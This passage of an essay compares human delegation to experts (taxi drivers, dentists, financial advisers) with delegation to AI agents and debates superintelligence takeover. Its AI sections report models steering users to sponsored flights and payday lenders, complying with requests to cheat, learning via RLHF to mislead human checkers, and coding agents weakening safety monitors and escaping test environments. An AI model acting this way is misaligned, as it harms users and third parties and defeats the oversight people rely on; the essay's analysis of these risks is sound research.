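Error explains the findings about estate agents and obstetricians less well. The estate agents acted differently when the money was their own, and the obstetricians' decisions changed with how their hospital earned money. The experts, or at least their colleagues, therefore seem to have known what would serve the client better.

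### Whether weaker clients lose more

Taxi rides are simple enough to separate dishonesty from error, because a driver in Athens usually knows the way and a detour does the passenger no good. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013), undercover passengers worked in groups of three, each taking a separate taxi to the same destination and leaving a minute or two apart. One passenger just gave the address in Greek. Another, also speaking Greek, mentioned not knowing the city. The third said the same thing in English, which suggested that this passenger didn't know the Greek fare rules either. Each carried a hidden satellite logger to record the route.

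Drivers had a clear reason to cheat, because they owned their taxis or leased them for a fixed sum and so kept whatever extra they charged. In the draft version, Balafoutas and colleagues estimate that a driver earned about 37 cents after fuel for each minute of a detour, compared with 16 cents for each minute stuck in traffic.

*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports the results of 348 taxi rides. Drivers hardly ever took apparent locals on detours. For passengers who said they didn't know the city, detours were about twice as long on average, whether they spoke Greek or English. Drivers overcharged about one English speaker in five but only about one Greek speaker in twenty. Passengers therefore lost money through whatever they seemed not to know. Greeks new to the city knew the fare rules and lost mainly on the route, whereas foreigners were vulnerable to both detours and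 overcharging.

This experiment comes close to an ideal test of the capability gap, because only the passenger's apparent knowledge changed while the drivers, incentives, law and trip stayed the same. Passengers' losses rose as the gap widened, which suggests that a gap can do harm by itself. But the losses were small, since an extra kilometer by day cost €0.66 and most drivers gave the foreigner an honest ride.

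American taxi records show a similar pattern. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi found that drivers lengthened airport trips by about 7 percent, with longer detours for passengers from out of town. *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (Tang 2020) found that the New York drivers who took detours did so almost every time, while the others almost never did. Both kinds of driver knew the streets better than their passengers, which let the dishonest ones take detours, but whether a passenger was cheated depended on which kind of driver they got. Cotra's young heir faces the same problem when choosing among saints and schemers.

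Some clients can protect themselves by showing that they know one relevant fact. Gottschalk and colleagues describe an experiment by Janet Currie and others in Chinese hospitals, where doctors earned kickbacks on the drugs they prescribed. Doctors gave antibiotics to 64 percent of test patients who only described flu-like complaints, and to 39 percent of those who also hinted that they knew antibiotics were overused.

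The man in Zurich tried a vaguer signal. On half of his visits, he told the dentist that he had sent his X-ray to an online service and was curious to see whether its diagnosis would match. This made no reliable difference to the advice he got. A dentist can probably explain away a website's diagnosis more easily than a doctor can explain away a rule that the patient already knows.

His clothes mattered more, at least when he didn't mention the website. On those visits, dentists recommended a filling 38 percent of the time when he looked poorer and 20 percent when he looked richer. Perhaps they assumed a richer patient was better informed, or wanted to keep him as a patient. The Athens drivers, by contrast, treated rich-looking and poor-looking passengers about equally.

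The broadest evidence comes from American financial advisers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used the disciplinary records of every registered adviser from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 percent did. Misconduct was concentrated at firms that served ordinary savers, and in counties with less education, more elderly people and higher incomes. Egan, Matvos and Seru suggest that some firms specialize in cheating people who don't know much about finance, while others use a clean reputation to attract people who do.

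Counties differ in many other ways, and high incomes probably attract dishonest advisers because there is more to take. But misconduct is usually recorded only after someone notices it, and clients who understand little may complain less. If so, the true gap is wider than the recorded one.

These studies all widen the gap by changing the client, whereas Hanson's claim was about changing the agent. A more skilled agent can also help the client more, as a better dentist is better at finding real cavities. The taxi results show what can happen when passengers can rule out fewer of the driver's tricks, but not what a cleverer driver would do.

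### Whether more intelligent people exploit others more

Experiments with games provide some evidence about the agent's side of delegation. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested volunteers on reasoning with abstract patterns. Without telling the volunteers, they sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, then had each group play the prisoner's dilemma for money.

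In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. If both do, each earns 48 points, and if neither does, each earns 25. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 50 and leaves the other with 12. After each round, the same pair has a 75 percent chance of playing again, so a player can expect three more rounds. Betraying a cooperator therefore gains a player 2 points, but if the other player then stops cooperating, the betrayer could earn 23 fewer points in each later round, or 69 fewer in total on average.

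Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. The higher-scoring players then moved toward almost full cooperation, while cooperation among the lower-scoring players declined, so in this setting the more intelligent people exploited each other less.

But their cooperation depended on the payoffs. When Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos lowered the chance of another round, so that players had less to lose later by betraying each other, the difference between the groups disappeared. The more intelligent players were apparently better at seeing their long-run interest, and weren't necessarily kinder.

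Each of these groups contained people of similar ability, whereas delegation usually involves people of unequal ability. The same researchers mixed the groups in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022). The lower-scoring players earned more in mixed groups than among themselves. This favors Hanson's side, since people did better with abler partners even though those partners were free to exploit them.

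The cooperation of intelligent players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is less reassuring for someone buying a credence good. A player in that game sees every betrayal and can punish it in the next round, but a patient may never learn that a filling was needless and may go back to the same dentist. If intelligent people cooperate because they foresee punishment, they should also be good at noticing when no punishment will come. None of these experiments tested players who could hide what they had done, and the range of ability was narrow because the players were mostly university students.

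### Liability, reputation and competition

Dulleck and colleagues set up markets in a laboratory to find out which rules protect clients best. Each of the 936 participants played either a buyer or a seller. A buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a major problem, and only the seller knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. The buyer paid the price either way and got 10 points only if the treatment worked. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points.

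With no rules, a selfish seller will always give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. This solves the buyer's problem half the time, so a treatment is worth 5 points on average. A buyer who expects this won't pay more than 3.4, because refusing to trade is worth 1.6. At that price, the seller makes only 1.4 and would also rather not trade. So nobody should trade, even though an honest trade would leave both sides better off.

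In theory, either of two rules should fix this. Under liability, a seller has to solve the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment the seller provided, so the seller can't charge for the other one. A seller can then set prices of, say, 5 and 9, which earn a profit of 3 on either treatment. Buyers can trust that seller, who would earn nothing extra by lying about which treatment they need.

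In practice, liability helped a great deal. Verifiability helped little because sellers seldom chose prices that made both treatments equally profitable, so they still had a reason to provide the wrong one. Letting buyers recognize sellers they had dealt with before also made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it didn't make the market work better overall unless sellers were liable.

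However, another laboratory study, *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013), found more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. Low prices left sellers with little reason to compete on quality. Schoar testified to Congress that honest financial advisers may lose business to rivals who make exaggerated promises if many clients know little about finance.

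Reputation seems to matter more outside the laboratory, at least in some trades. In a study of car repairs, Rasch and Waibel found that garages had a stronger incentive to overcharge if they cared little about their reputation or were short of money. But clients can only punish misconduct they notice. Egan, Matvos and Seru found that about half of the financial advisers caught in misconduct lost their jobs, and many of them soon found work at another firm.

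A second expert can judge the work when the client cannot, as auditors do for people under guardianship. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients like the man in Zurich need a filling. If dentists recommend one to all 30, and to 28 percent of the other 70, about 50 patients will get a recommendation, and 20 of them will not need the filling. A second dentist would catch 72 percent of these mistakes. The average patient with a recommendation would therefore save about 150 francs by paying 93 for another examination.

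Gottschalk and colleagues similarly calculate that a second opinion is worth its price if fewer than 47 percent of such patients need treatment. The calculation assumes that the second dentist's errors and temptations are independent of the first's. If all dentists learned the same mistake at dental school, or expected to share the profit, the second opinion would be worth much less.

### What the clients would have done alone

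Most of these studies compare a client with a better-informed client or with the expert, so they estimate agency loss. They don't show whether the clients would have done better with no expert at all, which varies a good deal between trades.

In childbirth, relying on experts who sometimes overtreat is fairly clearly better than going without them. In 1984 Andrew Kaunitz and colleagues reported on a religious group in Indiana whose members refused medical care and gave birth at home without trained help. Their babies died around birth about three times as often as other babies in the state. Three mothers died in 344 births, nearly a hundred times the state's rate. Three deaths is a small number, and the group differed from other people in more than its medical care. Still, two needless cesareans in 100 births are a small harm compared with death rates anywhere near these.

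House sellers seem to gain much less. In *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms* (2009), Igal Hendel, Aviv Nevo and François Ortalo-Magné compared homes in Madison, Wisconsin, that owners advertised themselves on a website with homes listed through agents. The agents sold homes faster but got no higher price on average, even before deducting their commission. Owners who chose the website may have been unusually good at selling, so an average client selling alone might do worse than they did.

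Savers may even end up worse off with a broker than without one. *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* (John Chalmers and Jonathan Reuter, 2020) studied university employees in Oregon whose retirement plan at first offered brokers and later didn't. Once new employees couldn't choose a broker, those who would probably have wanted one tended to choose a target-date fund, which shifts toward safer investments as the saver gets older. The brokers' clients took similar risks but earned less than they would have in these funds, partly because the brokers' fees averaged 0.9 percent a year.

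| Agent | Loss that researchers measured | Alternative to the agent | Likely net result for the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents | 3.7% of the sale price | Selling the home privately | Faster sale, perhaps at a loss after commission |
| Obstetricians | About 2 extra cesareans per 100 births | Birth without medical help | Very large gain |
| Dentists | Needless fillings advised on 28% of visits | No check-up | Unknown |
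| Taxi drivers | Detours and some false fares | Bus, or a long walk | Probably a gain for most |
| Brokers in Oregon | Fees of 0.9% a year, among other costs | Target-date fund | Loss |

The Oregon savers still relied on the experts who had designed the target-date funds and the employer who had put them on a short menu. They replaced an agent who earned more by giving bad advice with one who had fewer chances to profit from it. A principal who can't judge an expert may do well with a simple product that many other people have already checked, if one exists.

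The losses in the table also come from places with working laws. The Greek government licensed the Athens taxis and set their fares. American patients can sue their doctors, and regulators can ban a financial adviser. Clients could usually go elsewhere, though a woman in labor could not. Switching also does little for people who don't know they have been cheated. Dulleck and colleagues could remove liability in a laboratory, where only a few euros were at stake, but nobody has done this with real doctors.

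These experts also gained no power over their clients by cheating them. The dentist who sold a needless filling could not use the money to stop the patient from changing dentists, and the taxi driver could not keep the passenger from leaving at the end of the ride.

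## What happens when people delegate to today's AI systems

Researchers can put an AI agent through the same deal a thousand times, change its instructions, or swap it for a weaker one, and see what its user loses. They can't do this with human agents such as ministers or dentists. Nearly all the results date from 2025 and 2026, and many come from models that developers have since replaced with better ones.

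### How much people delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

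These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not all the research at OpenAI. The company also warns that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial that comes closer to testing Hanson's claim that a principal does better with a more capable agent. METR, which evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by the AI company Anthropic. Everyone had eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so the more capable agent was better for its users in this trial. But the task left little room for disloyalty, because the models had no obvious reason to keep the program slow and its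 speed was easy to measure.

Shoppers also delegate to AI systems. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45 percent of American consumers use AI to research products, and that about 23 percent bought something with its help in December 2025.

### When one side has the weaker agent

In December 2025 Anthropic set up a market in which AI agents traded its employees' belongings. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them again. One agent bought an employee the exact snowboard he already owned. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

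Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one version counted. In two versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its best. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the average price was about $20. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 in one version, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another.

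The people with Haiku didn't seem to notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Haiku's deals an average of 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had, a split that chance could easily produce. They may have cared more about which items they ended up with than about a couple of dollars. Still, they could compare all the results, while a real customer would see only one and have less chance of noticing a worse deal.

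Haiku bargained less well than Opus but, as far as anyone could tell, was just as loyal, so none of this was agency loss. The result is closer to Christiano's story of competing kingdoms, in which a child king has to rely on more capable ministers because the neighboring king has them.

Weaker agents cost sellers more than buyers in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study in which nine older models bargained over real cars, houses and electronic devices. The study compared deals in which a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, acted for both sides with deals for the same items in which one of three weaker models replaced it on one side. Giving the buyer a weaker agent raised the average price by only 1 or 2 percent, while giving the seller one lowered it by 7 to 14 percent. Sellers have costs to cover, so a price cut of that size would take a much larger share of their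 profit.

How well a model bargains depends on more than its ability. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations among nine newer models, in which only the buyer is told how much demand there is. When a stronger and a weaker model from the same company swapped roles, the division of the gains shifted by about 17 percentage points. But when models from different companies swapped roles, it shifted by 7 to 18 points, and Alibaba's highly capable Qwen flagship was the weakest seller against other companies' models.

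The split depended most on how patient the instructions told the agent to be. A user who badly needs a quick deal can therefore send an agent that bargains as if there were no hurry. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference to prices after accounting for the sellers' asking prices. Perhaps patience is a more useful instruction than aggression, or a market of 69 colleagues was too small and friendly to reveal the effect.

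### When the operator wants something else

In 2023, Phelps and Ranson reported in *Of Models and Tin Men* that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their users' wishes in a simple shopping task. Those models are long out of date, and recent studies mostly look at a more ordinary conflict, between users and the companies that operate their assistants. These companies can give an assistant standing instructions that the user never sees, and some now sell advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ads were reportedly bringing in money at a rate of about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026).

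*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models behave when the operator's interests conflict with the user's. In one test, the assistant worked for a flight-booking site with sponsors, and the user could take a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. Most of the models favored the company in many of these conflicts. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive flight 83 percent of the time. GPT 5.1 interrupted purchases to bring up a sponsored option 94 percent of the time.

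Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average. That flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the alternative cost $500 to $700, so users who always followed the advice would lose roughly $350 per trip on average. The models with the highest and lowest rates, 81 and 17 percent, were both small, so there was no simple link between a model's size and how often it recommended the sponsored flight.

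The most disturbing result came from a test in which the operator told the assistant to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and the user described being in financial trouble. The two OpenAI models mentioned a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 96 percent of theirs.

The exact rates deserve some caution because Maier and colleagues found that details missing from the original description could change a result greatly. With one scoring setting wrong, they measured a sponsored recommendation rate of about 5 percent, when they had expected about 65 percent.

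Users could defend themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table first, which cut the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations from 47 percent to 1 percent. In a somewhat similar way, the patients in China got fewer antibiotics when they hinted that they knew about overuse. But users have to think of asking, and most people don't notice when an assistant is steering them.

Salvi and colleagues let 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a book from a real catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The detection score in the table is the share of a reader's suspicions that were correct, or zero if the reader suspected nothing.

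| How readers shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time, so the persuasive chatbot redirected about two in five. Warnings and labels made no statistically reliable difference to what people chose. It also made little difference which of the five models did the persuading.

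The readers may not have lost much. Salvi and colleagues had picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. Readers could swap their book for a dollar, and those who had used the persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as the other readers did. After learning what the chatbot had been doing, about 5 percent of them took the money instead. The agency loss was therefore probably small, even though the steering was strong. The same steering toward an overpriced flight or a payday loan would do real damage.

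An operator could also harm its users without meaning to. Travel platforms often test a new message by checking whether more people book. *TourMart* (2026) points out that such a test can fail to distinguish a message that leads travelers to a better trip from one that pushes a worse trip with a higher commission. A company that keeps whatever sells best may end up using the second kind without knowing it.

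### When the judge is weaker than the agent

Minnesota's auditors know at least as much about bookkeeping as the guardians they check, but people who check an AI model's work may know much less than the model. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how far a weaker judge can be trusted.

The results are encouraging when the judge lacks only information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested judges on questions about a story they couldn't read. Two stronger models that could read it argued for different answers and quoted passages as evidence. Human judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. But these judges could follow the arguments, and a judge who couldn't might gain much less.

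Engels and colleagues studied a gap in general ability in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to deceive the other or slip something past it, and fitted curves to the results. They then estimated what would happen if the supervised model were 400 points stronger on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap at which the stronger side should win about ten contests out of eleven.

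Supervisors can improve their chances by working in steps, with each model checking one slightly stronger than itself. Even with the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated that supervision would succeed 52 percent of the time in debates and 10 percent of the time when the task was to find a backdoor hidden in code. The chances fell as the gap in ability between the supervisor and the model widened. These estimates are rough because they come from fitted curves and simple games. They also assume that the stronger model is trying to win, whereas a real supervisor would want to find out whether it is.

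A model can become harder to judge without any plan to deceive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. After the training, people accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming problems. Cotra's sycophants work in much the same way, since they require only a reward for pleasing someone who can't tell good work from bad.

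### When the user wants the agent to cheat

A loyal agent can still harm other people, as Richelieu harmed French taxpayers. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who could get a machine to cheat for them.

In the basic task, people rolled a die in private ten times and earned a cent for every point they reported, so they earned the most by always reporting a six. When people made their own reports, about 95 percent were honest. Others left the reporting to a machine. About 75 percent of them were honest if they had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll, and about half were honest if they only picked sample data to train it on. Some instead set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them get false reports without explicitly asking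 for them. Only about 15 percent of this group chose complete accuracy.

Written instructions, which are how most people now use AI, gave people less deniability. About a quarter asked for at least some cheating. In the die-rolling task, they asked human agents to cheat about as often as they asked AI models, but the models complied far more often. Human agents carried out only 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, even though complying would have earned them more. Four language models carried out about 95 percent of such requests in the die-rolling task and about 60 percent in a tax-evasion task.

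Adding a flat ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions greatly reduced misreporting by the models. A general reminder about fairness had a smaller effect. These additions worked better on GPT-4 than on the three newer models. All four models are now old, so current ones may well behave differently.

The people who cheated got exactly what they wanted from their agents, so there was no agency loss. The money they gained came from whoever paid it out or, in the tax task, from the Red Cross, which received the tax. A human agent's conscience was part of what protected these outsiders, and a perfectly obedient machine would remove that protection.

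Köbis and colleagues also let people choose among agents with known records, and people tended to prefer the dishonest ones, especially when the agents were machines. About 74 percent of participants, though, said they would rather do such tasks themselves in the future. AI Impacts suggested that people could stay safe by making AI systems compete for users. Such competition may help the users, but it could also reward systems for cheating everyone else.

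### Whether the agents have aims of their own

Some of the losses in these studies came from simple mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget about 12 percent of the time. Some agents told the seller their budget and then agreed to pay more than the list price. The stronger models exceeded the budget less than 3 percent of the time, so this kind of loss should shrink as models improve.

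The sponsored flights were a different problem, because the assistants were doing what their operator wanted. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily help the user, and might be better at selling those flights. The user could switch to an operator that doesn't sell advertising, or ask for a table of the available flights.

An agent with aims of its own would be more like Richard of Gloucester or one of Cotra's schemers. It would pursue the same aims regardless of who operated it or what instructions it was given, and the losses wouldn't necessarily shrink as it became more capable. The bargaining and advertising studies provide little evidence about such agents, because the researchers supplied the conflicting aims themselves.

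Ministers and estate agents already have their own interests when they take the job, whereas a model gets its motives, if it has any, from training. Its developers could therefore in principle remove any conflict of interest before anyone delegates to it. That would work only if what the model learns in training carries over to situations that training didn't cover.

There is some evidence that training can improve how AI models behave. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models then behaved better when they faced dilemmas themselves, and on one set of fictional cases their misbehavior fell to almost nothing. The models also improved when trained on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well.

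Training a model directly on cases like those in the test worked less well. It raised the model's test score but didn't improve its behavior in separate audits. The child in Cotra's story faces roughly the same risk, because an applicant who has practiced for the interview may do well only in the interview. Teaching the reasons seems to have had a broader effect, though good behavior in fictional dilemmas doesn't prove that a model will behave well in real ones.

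Anthropic's own interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, is less optimistic. In a December 2026 update on the team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two findings could both be true, because some kinds of training may carry over much better than others. Still, I take Lindsey's warning seriously, because Anthropic sells Claude and has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

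Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes. California has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. An agent might weaken a monitor because it has an aim of its own, such as escaping supervision. Or the monitor might be in the way of an assigned task, and nobody had thought to rule out that way of finishing it, which economists would call a case of unawareness. The facts fit both explanations, and the difference matters a good deal for what to expect from more capable agents.

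### Agents that people can still replace

In the experiments, an agent's job ended when the researchers stopped, even if its user couldn't step in sooner, and the worst outcome for the user was usually a bad deal. No agent had custody of its principal, as Richard had of Edward V, or controlled the principal's army. It was practically impossible for a principal to lose their position, so the fact that none did is no evidence about agents that would be hard to remove.

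Good behavior by a replaceable agent is also hard to interpret. Bismarck left office when Wilhelm II dismissed him, but he had no troops to resist with. An AI agent that serves its user faithfully today may be loyal, may have no long-term aims, or may not yet have anything to gain from disloyalty. More trials under the same conditions won't show which of these is true.

Current AI systems can show whether agents are becoming harder to dismiss. In a survey for OpenAI's November report that posed a hypothetical trade, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. Nobody had to make the trade, and people are often wrong about what they would do in such a case. But if the answers are even roughly right, switching off its agents would hurt a research team about as much as losing a large part of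 its staff, and would be harder still if competing teams kept theirs.

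## Whether the human record applies to superintelligent AI

Ministers, guardians and dentists are all people, and the AI models in the shopping and bargaining experiments did work that people can do too. Superintelligent AI would be a different kind of agent because it would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Predicting how it would treat people from how ministers treated kings is an argument by analogy. It requires a claim about what happened when people delegated to abler agents, and a second claim that superintelligent AI would resemble those agents in whatever made them loyal or disloyal. The second claim is much harder to defend, and both pessimists who cite Richard III and optimists who cite the family doctor need it.

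### Hinton's question

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, makes the pessimistic case by asking how often a much less smart thing controls a much smarter one. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* reports that when he asked this on the Big Technology podcast, the host answered "Zero".

Hinton allows one exception, a mother and her baby, which was the only example he knew, according to Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI*. Evolution has wired the mother so that she can't stand the baby's crying, and she cares about its welfare. Hinton added that the gap in intelligence between them is small compared with the one he expects between people and AI. He gave the same single example to Zhao (2025), and by then he had based a proposal on it. At a conference in August 2025, he urged developers to build AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her child, Fortune (2025)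 reported. He wanted AI mothers instead of AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother", as TechCentral.ie quotes him.

But a baby controls its mother only in a weak sense. It can wake her at night, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and whether it gets vaccinated. It has no position to lose, and it does well because she loves it. Hinton's exception therefore shows good service without control, and his proposal accepts that people could no longer dismiss their AI systems.

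The answer "zero" is also weak evidence, because there have been hardly any attempts. People are much smarter than gorillas and have them at their mercy, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "gorilla problem". But gorillas never hired or trained humans, so this is not a case of delegation. If "much smarter" means a gap that wide, nobody has yet tried delegating across it, and the record cannot show how often it would succeed.

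When the gap in intelligence is smaller, there are many cases of less intelligent people controlling more intelligent ones. Slave owners controlled many people cleverer than themselves, and dictators still do. These cases show that force, law and the difficulty of organizing a revolt can outweigh a difference in intelligence. They aren't very reassuring, though, because slaves were on average as intelligent as their owners, and the owners kept control through violence. Several American states also made it a crime to teach slaves to read, evidently because lawmakers feared what slaves might do with more knowledge. AI developers, by contrast, have trained their models on a large share of everything people have written.

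### Leaders with cleverer staff

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, offers the more reassuring counterexample of political, business and military leaders, who often have staff smarter than they are (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*). He saw no reason to feel threatened by leading smarter machines. In 2025 he told a conference that people would be the boss even of superintelligent AI, according to Entrepreneur. In May 2026 he still expected everyone to become a boss, and thought a sense of strategy would matter more than skill at managing people (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026).

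LeCun is right that leaders commonly rely on advisers who know more than they do, and that this usually works. But a president who takes advice from a physicist can ask a second physicist, and neither is likely to be better than the president at winning elections. The physicist also wants a salary and commands no troops. A superintelligent AI would be better than the president at both physics and winning elections, so the president would have no field left in which to judge it.

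LeCun also argues that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and has little to do with intelligence. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argues that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct behind that urge. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* similarly warns against attributing to AI the selfishness that natural selection tends to produce in living things. If these arguments are right, superintelligent AI would lack a motive that probably drove many of history's usurpers.

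Hinton replies that control is useful for almost any purpose, so an AI system could seek it without any instinct. He gives Lazarus the example of a baby in a high chair who drops a spoon, watches its mother pick it up, and drops it again. The baby is learning to control its mother because that will help it get other things. He also thinks something like evolution could begin among machines. If several systems could copy themselves, the one that made the most copies would replace the others, and being nice to humans might not help it do so.

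Katja Grace, who also worked on AI Impacts' argument about loss of control, accepts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that power is useful but asks how much effort it takes to get. She says that taking over the universe would, all else equal, help her find romance, but she doesn't try because it would take an absurd amount of effort. AI systems might find it easier, but someone has to show that it would be easy enough to be worth attempting. The historical cases suggest that the difficulty depends on the principal's position as well as the agent's ability. Bismarck would have found it very hard to resist dismissal because the army obeyed the emperor. An AI system would find it much easier if its principals had already given it control of the army.

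### How much intelligence matters

Grace also doubts that greater intelligence reliably brings power. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 percent of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians seem to be only slightly smarter than their voters, and Mensa, a club for people with high IQs, is not especially powerful.

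The usual argument against applying the human record is that all human brains are very similar, so comparing people can't show what a very large difference in ability would do. Grace responds that human ability varies widely in chess. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale. By the rough guesses she found, an amateur is 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't match the world champion until 1997, so they took about four decades to cross the human range.

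This shows that the human range is wide compared with the range below it, but superintelligence would be above it. Chess programs have passed the top of the human range, and the world champion now has no realistic chance against the best of them. The earnings figures also compare people who each have one body and 24 hours in a day. Someone with an IQ of 130 who could work around the clock in ten thousand places at once would earn much more than an extra $18,500.

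Grace's more important argument is that people get most of their power from society. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is richer because he inherits what millions of people worked out and can trade and communicate with so many others. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though it hired the mathematician John von Neumann. So a machine somewhat smarter than any person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole civilization. It would probably sell its work like everyone else, and its owners would keep the money.

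This is a good reply to stories in which a single, slightly superhuman machine takes over in a week, but it is less convincing about large numbers of machines. A hundred thousand copies of a system as able as a good physicist would be comparable to the Manhattan Project. Grace herself guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, and she concedes that it might take power in the long run.

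She also points out that an AI system's power would depend on what people let it do. They might not let it own property, vote or hold important jobs. But this safeguard works only as long as people keep these limits, and delegating decisions to AI systems means giving them important jobs.

### The comparison with corporations

Grace then rewrites the argument for AI doom with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals, such as maximizing revenue, that differ from what is good for humanity. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goals, and corporations can do far more than any individual. The argument therefore implies that corporations will take control and ruin the future, yet few people expect them to.

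The strongest objection to treating corporations as a precedent for superintelligent AI is that corporations are made of people. A company that planned to poison a city would need chemists, drivers and accountants, who live in the same world as everyone else and could refuse, resign or call the police. In Köbis and colleagues' die-rolling task, human agents refused most requests for full cheating, whereas language models carried out nearly all of them.

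Grace anticipated this answer. She says that if corporations are safe because of their human staff, the argument for AI doom should include that point. Including it is easy and makes the argument more plausible, because the argument then implies danger mainly from agents that can manage without people. It also implies that corporations will become more dangerous as they replace their staff with AI.

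Corporations also have a worse record than the comparison implies. The East India Company was made up of people, yet it kept taxing Bengal through a famine. Many of its Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857, and the British government took over its territories the next year. The Company lost power because it depended on human soldiers and because a stronger state could overrule it.

### Why AI could be more dangerous than human agents

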